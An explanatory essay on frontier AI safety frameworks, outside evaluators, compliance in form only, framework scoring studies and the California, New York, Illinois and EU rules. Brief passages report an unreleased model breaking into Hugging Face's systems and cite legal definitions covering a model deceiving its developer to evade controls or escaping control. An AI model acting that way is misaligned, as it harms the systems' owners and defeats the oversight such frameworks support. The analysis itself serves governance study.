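# Frontier AI safety frameworks and the outside evaluators who check them

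## Safety frameworks, outside evaluators and compliance in form only

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Many of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which severe risks they test for, what results count as dangerous and what they will do in response. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The documents have different names (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework), but most are built around what the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls if-then commitments, in which the developer commits in advance to take a specified step if a model reaches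 a specified capability.

The company that writes a safety framework also applies it and usually reports the results. Readers of the published document can't tell whether the tests influenced the decision to release a model or whether staff wrote them up to fit a decision already made. One response is to use outside evaluators, which are organisations that test a developer's models or assess its safety practices. One difficulty is that the developer often decides whether to let them in.

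### One model from test to release

Suppose OpenAI trains a model, Larch, that is unusually good at biology. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, staff write a threat model before Larch exists, describing how an AI model could contribute to a severe harm, and derive thresholds from it. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Biology has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". Larch reaches "High" if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could run the whole engineering process without human intervention once someone connects it to the equipment.

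Automated tests then cover the stages of making a weapon, from idea to release. For each test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold beforehand, a score that suggests the model may have crossed the line. To bring out as much of Larch's ability as they can, the testers use its strongest settings and a variant that rarely refuses, since a refusal would hide an ability that an attacker might later unlock. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

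The scores go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. They inform the group's decision but don't determine it. The group can decide that Larch has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs a "deep dive", which might mean laboratory studies or tests by outsiders.

Say the group finds that Larch is High. Staff then list the ways someone could use it to do severe harm and match each to a safeguard. They might train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor for misuse, restrict access to trusted users, or protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. They also decide how well each safeguard has to work and how to measure that. A Safeguards Report sets all this out, along with the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient.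 OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation. If OpenAI releases Larch, it publishes its results and reasoning, normally in a system card, a document released with a model that reports its tests and safeguards.

Two clauses in OpenAI's framework give the company discretion. The first lets it lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise and stays more protective than the competitor. Under the second, OpenAI brings in outside testers only when it decides that a release warrants them.

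This has since happened with a real model, in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to all of the model's agentic uses, including during training. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it placed Astra at Critical, making it the company's first model at that level. Two days later, it released Astra with strengthened protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

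Other companies' frameworks have many of the same parts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, looked for nine parts and found all nine in six of the frameworks, including OpenAI's.

| Part of the framework | What it settles | Companies with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
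| Capability thresholds | Which abilities call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | How the company prevents theft of the model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | How it limits misuse after release | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold a model back | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Whether tests bring out all that the model can do | 7 |
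| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Who oversees the policy, inside and outside | 12 |
| Updating | How the policy may change | 12 |

All twelve companies promise deployment safeguards, some form of oversight and a way of revising the policy. Fewer state when they would stop. The fewest commit to fully eliciting a model's capabilities during testing, which may be the most important commitment because a threshold does little if the test underestimates the model.

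### How frameworks spread

METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024. Later that May, at a government summit on AI in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined afterwards. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that more than half of the frameworks in existence by late 2025 had appeared that year. At the end of 2025, the index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a published framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

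The European Union's AI Act and then California's Senate Bill 53 introduced legal duties in 2025 and 2026, with New York's RAISE Act to follow. GovAI, a research institute, considers the companies' own framework documents a foundation for all three laws (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The California statute requires large developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. The public can check whether a developer has written and published one, but implementation and compliance happen inside the company.

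Frameworks also change often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions, five of them from between February and July 2026. The February revision changed the most. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful set the pace. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026. Anyone checking whether a company followed its framework therefore has to find the version in force on the day of the decision.

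### What a list is good for

A safety framework is like a checklist. People write the steps in advance, when they are calm, and require a stop where they expect to be tempted to hurry, because a required step is harder to skip than one they only intend to take. AI developers face this temptation because a finished model earns nothing until it is released.

Anthropic (2026) calls this effect a "forcing function" and gives an example. It built classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers, to meet its own standard for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. It switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic is assessing its own work here, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

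A checklist can also replace the judgement it was meant to prompt. Suppose Larch scores below the threshold on every automated test, but a tester notices it doing something worrying that no test covers. A team following a checklist may have no place to record this. OpenAI addresses the problem by leaving room for judgement, and it warns readers not to treat its examples of safeguards as a "definitive checklist". But that discretion also makes it possible for a panel to talk itself into a launch.

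Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial to find out more. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish, and the results were still ambiguous. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. Later versions of its framework ask for a "strong argument" that a model is safe instead of setting fixed safety levels, and Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what a good argument looks like. Better drafting probably won't solve this problem, because rules specific enough to bind a company will miss some risks, and loosening the rules to cover those risks makes them less binding.

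### Compliance as ceremony

In *Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan tried to explain why organisations have such similar departments, procedures and plans when so much of the daily work ignores them. They argued that organisations adopt the structures their surroundings regard as proper because doing so brings legitimacy and resources and helps them survive, whether or not the structure improves the work. Where the structure would interfere with the work, people keep the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Staff do the job informally, outsiders see the formal structure, and everyone avoids inspecting too closely, relying on one another's good faith.

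Ceremonial compliance means meeting a requirement in documents and procedures without changing the underlying decisions. This can happen without anyone lying, since the people who write the framework may believe all of it but not be the ones who set the launch date.

AI safety frameworks have spread under the conditions in which Meyer and Rowan would expect decoupling. Companies adopted them amid public pledges and then legal duties, and Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers comply and no standardised external audits. This is only a reason for suspicion, because companies facing the same dangers will also copy good ideas from one another. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its two internal reports and credits Meta's with helping to shape its criteria for which risks to track.

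The same caution applies to the separate documents that companies now write for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the new laws, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own practice. Anthropic has a similar pair of documents. This separation looks like decoupling, but it could equally be a sensible way to handle statutes that define their terms differently from the company. The only way to tell is to see which document staff use when they make decisions about a model.

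The theory also makes it harder to judge a company that weakens its promises. GovAI's researchers wrote of Anthropic's February revision that honesty about constraints is, on balance, better than keeping commitments the company won't follow in practice. If they are right that Anthropic wouldn't have followed the old commitments, dropping them narrowed the gap between document and conduct, though it left the public with a weaker promise. Anthropic also considered a more ceremonial option, defining its higher safety levels so that compliance would be easy, but rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

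Sending in an auditor doesn't necessarily help. Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) that auditing had spread from company accounts into hospitals, universities and much of public life without much evidence that it worked. Auditors can rarely check the work itself at a reasonable cost, so they check the organisation's own system of control. The organisation learns to produce the records they look for, and people are reassured. In Larch's case, an auditor could confirm that the Safeguards Report exists, has every required part and reached the advisory group before release, without learning whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Power also worried about the reverse of decoupling, in which auditing does affect the work and shifts it towards whatever is easy to record.

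### Content, adherence and effect

People arguing about whether frameworks "work" often conflate three questions: whether the framework contains definite commitments (content), whether the company followed it (adherence), and whether the company would have acted differently without it (effect).

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The trigger for the halt is fairly definite, but the condition for ending it is much looser because OpenAI writes the standard.

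The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of training meant for deployment and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Whether this amounts to the promised halt depends on which safeguards were in place on which day, and an outsider would need internal records to establish that.

Whether a framework changes what a company does is even harder to establish. Shortly before OpenAI tightened its measures, a different, unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the tighter measures were not solely a response to the breach. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, which suggests it is more than a formality. But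 the overhead doesn't show whether OpenAI added the monitoring because of its framework or because of the breach.

A well-written framework is weak evidence that the company follows it, and following it is weak evidence that the framework changed what the company does. A company can't break a promise that is vague enough, and it can keep a precise promise that only describes what it already planned to do. It can also miss a deadline in its framework and still have built safeguards that it would never have built without the framework. Evidence is also harder to get at each step. Anyone can read the text, but checking adherence requires access to records, and measuring effect requires a comparison with a company that had no framework.

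### Evaluations and audits

Outside evaluators check a developer's work because the developer knows the most about its model, stands to profit from releasing it, and employs the people who apply the safety framework. Someone with less at stake may catch errors that insiders miss, and gives the public more reason to believe the result. Evaluators include non-profits such as METR, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and academic specialists. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

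An evaluation measures something about a model, such as how much Larch helps a novice or how long its safeguards hold out against a skilled attacker. An audit checks a developer's conduct or claims against a stated standard and concludes, for example, whether OpenAI ran the tests its framework requires and whether the advisory group saw the report before release. Larch could pass an audit because every step was done in order, even if an evaluation showed that its safeguards fail within an afternoon. An audit would also fault the release of a model that evaluations had found harmless if the required paperwork was missing.

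Unlike an evaluation, an audit also depends on how clear the standard is. OpenAI promises outside testing of a model's capabilities only where it deems this warranted, and even then only "when available and feasible". An auditor could check every record and still find it hard to say that the company had broken that promise.

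## Judging what a framework commits a company to do

A sentence in a safety framework is a commitment only if it rules something out. A reader can test this by trying to describe something the company might do that would violate the sentence. If other wording in the document excuses every example, the sentence expresses little more than an intention.

A complete commitment has a triggering event, a measurement that shows whether that event has happened, a required action, a deadline, a decision-maker and sometimes an exception. Companies tend to scatter these parts over many pages, so the reader has to collect them before judging the commitment.

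### OpenAI's promise to halt

The clause OpenAI had to apply to Astra is a good one to practise on. It requires the company, at the Critical level, to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The other parts of the commitment are elsewhere in the document.

| Part | What the framework provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | With tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal alone | How many systems are "many", and how well defended is "hardened" |
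| Measurement | Automated tests with indicative scores, then the Safety Advisory Group's judgement of all the evidence | The scores, and when the group must order deeper tests |
| Required action | Halt further development | Whether this covers testing, internal use and the training of successor models |
| Deadline | None | How soon the group must reach a finding |
| Decision-maker | The group recommends and OpenAI's leadership decides; a board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it | When leadership may decide without the group |
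| Exception | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones | Whether this can shorten a halt |

The next step is to imagine, for each part of the list, the worst behavior it would allow from the company. The loose words in the trigger matter less than one might expect. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold without anyone having to settle what "many" means, because Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

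The condition for ending the halt is much weaker because OpenAI writes the Critical standard itself and only has to specify the safeguards. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it didn't promise to. Suppose Larch, the imaginary model that is good at biology, reaches the Critical level in that field, where the same duty to halt applies. OpenAI could write a short standard, call it Critical and resume training the next day. A separate passage adds a little protection by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but OpenAI's own advisory group judges what is sufficient. From the text alone, a reader couldn't show that OpenAI had broken its word.

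The missing deadline matters almost as much. The duty to halt begins with a finding, and the framework sets no deadline for the group to make one. With Astra, more than three weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning and its formal finding. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow down Astra's development, as its framework required, although the word in the framework is "halt". On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 28 August the company restarted a large training run that it had paused. Four days later OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, so there was no period between the two announcements when it had to halt development.

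Compliance with this clause reveals very little, because a company that had done far less than OpenAI could also have claimed to comply. OpenAI may well have acted responsibly, since it held back training and delayed parts of the release before it had formally declared the model Critical.

A clause with a date is easier to check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to producing a risk report, a written argument about how much danger its models pose, every three to six months, so anyone can tell when one is late. It also commits the company to an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed. This deadline is less firm because the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes the determination, and the company can't miss the deadline before then, however long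 the determination takes.

Both of those clauses are about publishing documents. Anthropic is much less definite about stopping development. It will delay development to contain catastrophic risk if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts only until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether such conditions hold.

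### Scoring twelve frameworks

Reading one clause this way takes an afternoon. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) did something similar for all the frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. They worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and assessed twelve companies on 65 criteria, making 780 judgements.

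The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and fall under four headings. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, and risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and governance covers who decides and who checks. Each criterion gets one of seven marks: 0% if the framework doesn't mention it, or 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A framework that says "we may consider" gets a lower mark than one that says "we will". The researchers weighted the criteria by their own view of how much each matters. The four headings count equally, so Anthropic's 34% is the average of 26, 21, 41 and 49.

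Two researchers did the first round of scoring, one of them taking governance and the other the rest, and two more reviewed the results for consistency. The 2026 revision of the study gives these scores, in per cent:

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 41 | 26 | 21 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 38 | 32 | 28 | 33 |
| G42 | 38 | 24 | 17 | 18 | 24 |
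| Meta | 15 | 20 | 23 | 27 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 12 | 27 | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 25 | 28 | 7 | 13 | 18 |
| Amazon | 21 | 23 | 11 | 16 | 18 |
| xAI | 16 | 5 | 22 | 21 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 23 | 14 | 14 | 11 | 16 |
| Magic | 10 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Naver | 18 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Median | 20 | 21 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Best of all peers | 75 | 54 | 47 | 39 | 54 |

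The last row combines the highest mark any company earned on each criterion, using the usual weights. A company that copied every best passage from its peers would score 54%, three times the median. This undercuts the excuse that nobody could write a stronger framework yet, but it doesn't show that one company could do everything in the composite. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark belongs to a company outside the five that the study treats as leading in capability. Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

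Differences of a point or two in the table are not a fair basis for ranking companies. Anthropic leads OpenAI only because of its governance score, and OpenAI comes first on the average of the other three headings. Anthropic's score is also for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which the company has since replaced. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

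### What hardly any company promises

Finding unknown risks is among the lowest-scoring criteria. Nine of the twelve companies score zero for committing to look for kinds of danger that aren't already on their lists, and the other three score at most 10%. A framework built around biology, cybersecurity and a few other categories may work well for those and still miss new kinds of danger.

No company says how much risk it will accept in terms that an outsider could verify, which would require both a severity and a probability. OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars, but it doesn't say what probability of that harm it would tolerate. Without that probability, nobody can work out whether a threshold is in the right place. Meta scores highest for defining a risk tolerance, at 22%.

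The median score for measures against loss of control, where a model itself acts harmfully and people can't stop it, is 6%. Companies mostly describe research they intend to do. No company scores above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to drop its refusals). All twelve score zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators write reports without interference.

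Promises to stop score somewhat better, but the highest mark is only 50%, shared by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. xAI lost marks for saying only that it "may" shut a system down, which doesn't commit it to doing so. Meta lost them because its trigger applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no longer counts once a competitor's can do the same thing. OpenAI lost them because it commits to halting development but doesn't address withdrawing a model already in use.

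The study's averages can hide this kind of failure, because a missing part can leave a clause without force yet lower a weighted average by only a few points. OpenAI scores 50% for promising to halt, but on a separate item it scores 10%, the lowest score mentioned, for saying how secure a model has to be. That security standard is part of what would end the halt, so a reader has to consider both items together to judge whether the promise binds OpenAI.

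### Two other yardsticks

SaferAI mostly checks whether a commitment is there. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) start from the harder question of whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. They propose seven criteria, grouped under effectiveness, adherence and assurance, with 21 indicators to make them concrete. Graders mark each criterion from A to F.

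Under effectiveness, for example, graders look for a credible account of how the company's tests and safeguards would lower risk, and for evidence that the account is correct. They also check whether the framework would still work despite mistakes, such as by applying safeguards before a model reaches the danger level and having a second method if the first fails. A framework with a precise threshold in the wrong place would score well on SaferAI's criterion for defining thresholds but badly on effectiveness. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a threshold that is set too high.

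The rubric's weakness is that people have to agree on the grades. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung suggest assigning them through surveys of outside researchers, Delphi studies (in which experts grade, discuss their reasons and then grade again) or audits with access to confidential material and key staff. They admit that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively and that six grades may be too many to tell apart. They also leave the criteria unweighted, although some probably matter more than others. They published the rubric as a proposal and did not grade any company with it, so there are no results to compare with SaferAI's.

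A third approach compares frameworks with the standards that other industries already use. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford memo, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards, mainly ISO 31000, which covers risk management in general, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI.

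Researchers have found that the frameworks rarely justify their thresholds or connect test results to the likelihood and severity of real harm. It is also unclear whether a company's risk levels are consistent across domains, for example whether "High" in biology means about as much risk as "High" in cybersecurity. Aviation regulators, by contrast, use an explicit criterion. They require catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or roughly once in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

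The standards also have gaps. They are abstract, and the international body behind ISO 31000 reviews its standards only every five years. They generally assume that a product has an intended use, which a general-purpose model lacks. Ziosi and colleagues found useful features in the frameworks that the standards lack, such as stress tests by outsiders and early warning signs that trigger deeper testing. They recommend combining the two and say companies should justify each threshold, state in advance which decisions a result can lead to, and define when they will bring in external experts.

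This agrees with SaferAI's findings, but it isn't independent confirmation, because three of the memo's authors worked at SaferAI. One of them, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the scoring study and the earlier paper that the study's criteria come from. A company could also follow ISO 31000 closely and still have no clause that would stop a launch, because the standard describes a process for managing risk and leaves the company to set its own criteria.

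### Detail on paper

A system that scores documents rewards companies for what they write down. Amazon scores highest on protecting its models from theft, at 74%, because it published nearly three pages on security, detailed enough to name encryption standards. OpenAI and Anthropic each score 40%. The scores don't show whether Amazon's models are harder to steal, and a company might have good security reasons for publishing less.

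Scoring a company on its promises can also overrate it. xAI is among the top scorers for promising to disclose its risk assessments, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share evaluation results. They say their method may overrate companies that promise a lot but do little, and underrate companies that do a lot but publish little.

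Scores seem to depend a good deal on which evidence a scorecard counts. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also counts conduct such as safety research, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The two scorecards could both be right, since Meta wrote more explicit commitments about modelling threats and monitoring released models, and which company is safer is a separate question.

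A low score is therefore decent evidence that outsiders would struggle to hold the company to the text of its framework, but much weaker evidence that the company is careless.

### The case for leaving things open

Developers argue that much of the vagueness reflects real uncertainty. The science of testing is young, and a company that commits to exact tests today may be running the wrong ones next year. Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. Its first policy required tests every three months, and it found that this pushed teams to test frequently when they should have been improving the tests. In 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. It also dropped fixed numbers for how much computing power to use in drawing out a model's abilities, because new research can make them obsolete.

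Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an even better example of a company trying to write a definite clause and finding it difficult, rather than avoiding one. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic still had to revise the wording in April 2026 and again in July. One problem was whether to count a case where the pace of progress stayed level but would have slowed without AI's help. Anthropic decided that it wouldn't count.

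Stelling and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish between a framework that helps a company learn to manage risk, where loose wording may be fine, and one that lets outsiders hold the company to account. They judge current frameworks better suited to the first purpose, which is awkward now that laws treat these documents as enforceable.

Immature science could explain vagueness about risk analysis, where a framework combining the best passages from every company would score only 39%, but not about governance, where such a framework would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. Yet eight of the twelve companies score zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven score zero for internal audit. Some may have these people and not mention them, although it would be easy to do so.

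A company can keep its discretion without adopting exact rules and still record how it used that discretion. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and to log the differences. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. It also says it will report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described. These commitments don't determine Anthropic's decisions in advance, but they make it harder for the company to change course quietly.

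Change logs matter because without one, an outsider can't easily tell whether a company revised its framework because it had learned something or because it was backing away from a commitment. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had both loosened some wording between versions without a clear explanation. Even when a company keeps a log, an entry may explain little. Anthropic's July 2026 entry lists five changes and gives reasons for most of them. But its February 2026 entry, from when the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, describes the update as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate post. That post gives extensive reasons, but they are the company's own account, written after it had decided.

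OpenAI could make its clause much tighter without any advance in the science. It could leave "Critical" as loosely defined as it is now and still promise that the advisory group will rule within fourteen days of the first test that can't exclude that level. It could also promise to stop training the model until the group rules, and require the board committee to sign any exception and publish the reason. An auditor with access to the records could then catch a breach. But a false alarm could halt the model's training for two weeks while OpenAI's competitors carried on, which is presumably one reason such clauses are rare.

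## Checking what the law requires and who enforces it

In California, a large developer that violates its own safety framework now also breaks the law. Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)*. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect later, and the European Union has a code of practice that covers many of the same topics. The state laws penalize a company for departing from its framework but let the company decide most of what the framework contains.

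### California's template

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a "large frontier developer" to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The term covers any developer that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

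The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten matters, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, risks from internal use and the use of outside assessors. That wording requires very little, since a company that uses outside assessors only when it sees fit still has an approach to describe. OpenAI's promise of outside testing "when available and feasible" would probably meet the requirement on outside assessors.

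The company also publishes a transparency report with each new model, which can be part of the system card. The report summarises the risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved, though the company may lawfully involve none. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it has followed its framework, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

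Under California's law, a company can change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The statute doesn't settle which version binds the company in the meantime, so a developer might weaken a clause, release a model under the weaker wording and publish the change four weeks later. Anthropic has made a stricter promise to publish each version by the day it takes effect.

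SB 53 also gives companies 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers death or injury from tampering with model weights or from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. This definition is narrow enough that a model breaking into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify.

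### New York's changes

New York first passed a tougher law, the RAISE Act, and then rewrote it to resemble California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the rewrite cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a company at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and each later one $3 million, down from $30 million.

The amended text, New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, still goes further than California's in a few places. A company has to describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten matters. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law, so it could define "in detail". It can also consider extra reporting requirements. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs, and the office will publish a list of registered developers.

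New York's reporting deadline is also harder to put off, because the 72 hours start as soon as the company either determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe one has. But New York dropped protections for whistleblowers, which California has. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls the omission a missed opportunity.

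### Annual audits in Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to mandate independent audits of this kind. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the framework and audit duties until 1 January 2028.

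From then on, each large developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the Act's framework section. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with technical experts in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The final report states whether the company has substantially complied, describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. It also discloses the methods used and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs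 it.

Within 30 days the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If those officials ask for access to the report, the Act again entitles them only to a redacted version. The company makes the redactions, which must be necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws. The people who decide whether to bring a case may therefore see less than the auditor did.

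The auditor's work is largely to check whether the company followed its own framework, and that part of the audit can be no stricter than the company's promises. An auditor would record a deviation if a developer promised two weeks of outside testing and allowed nine days, but probably not if the developer had promised only to "consider" testing.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. These duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, and to smaller models that the European AI Office designates. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties, and signatories of its safety chapter agree to write and follow a framework.

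The code requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions. According to CSIS, a company can skip it if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if the company can't find adequate experts. The company is the first to judge how similar the two models are and how good an evaluator has to be. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Developers complained that even with these exceptions, the requirement went beyond the AI Act.

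European reporting duties are broader than American ones. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A breach that California's definition doesn't cover could easily fall under the five-day rule.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code, safety chapter |
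|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must follow the framework rules | Developers with revenue above $500m and a model above 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | Signatories with models above 10²⁵ operations or designated by the AI Office |
| What they must publish | Framework; a report with each new model | The same, with a framework "in detail" | The same as California, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
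| Is departing from one's own framework an offence? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in itself; the offence is breaching the AI Act |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to people | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to people | As in New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m for the first violation, $3m for each later one | As in New York | Under the AI Act, €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
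| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | AI Act duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

### Companies write the rules that bind them

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited developers from deploying models that failed defined safety tests, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026), SB 53 doesn't define an adequate assessment, prescribe any tests or prohibit the release of a model that fails the tests its developer chose. SB 53 would forbid such a release only if the developer's own framework prohibited it.

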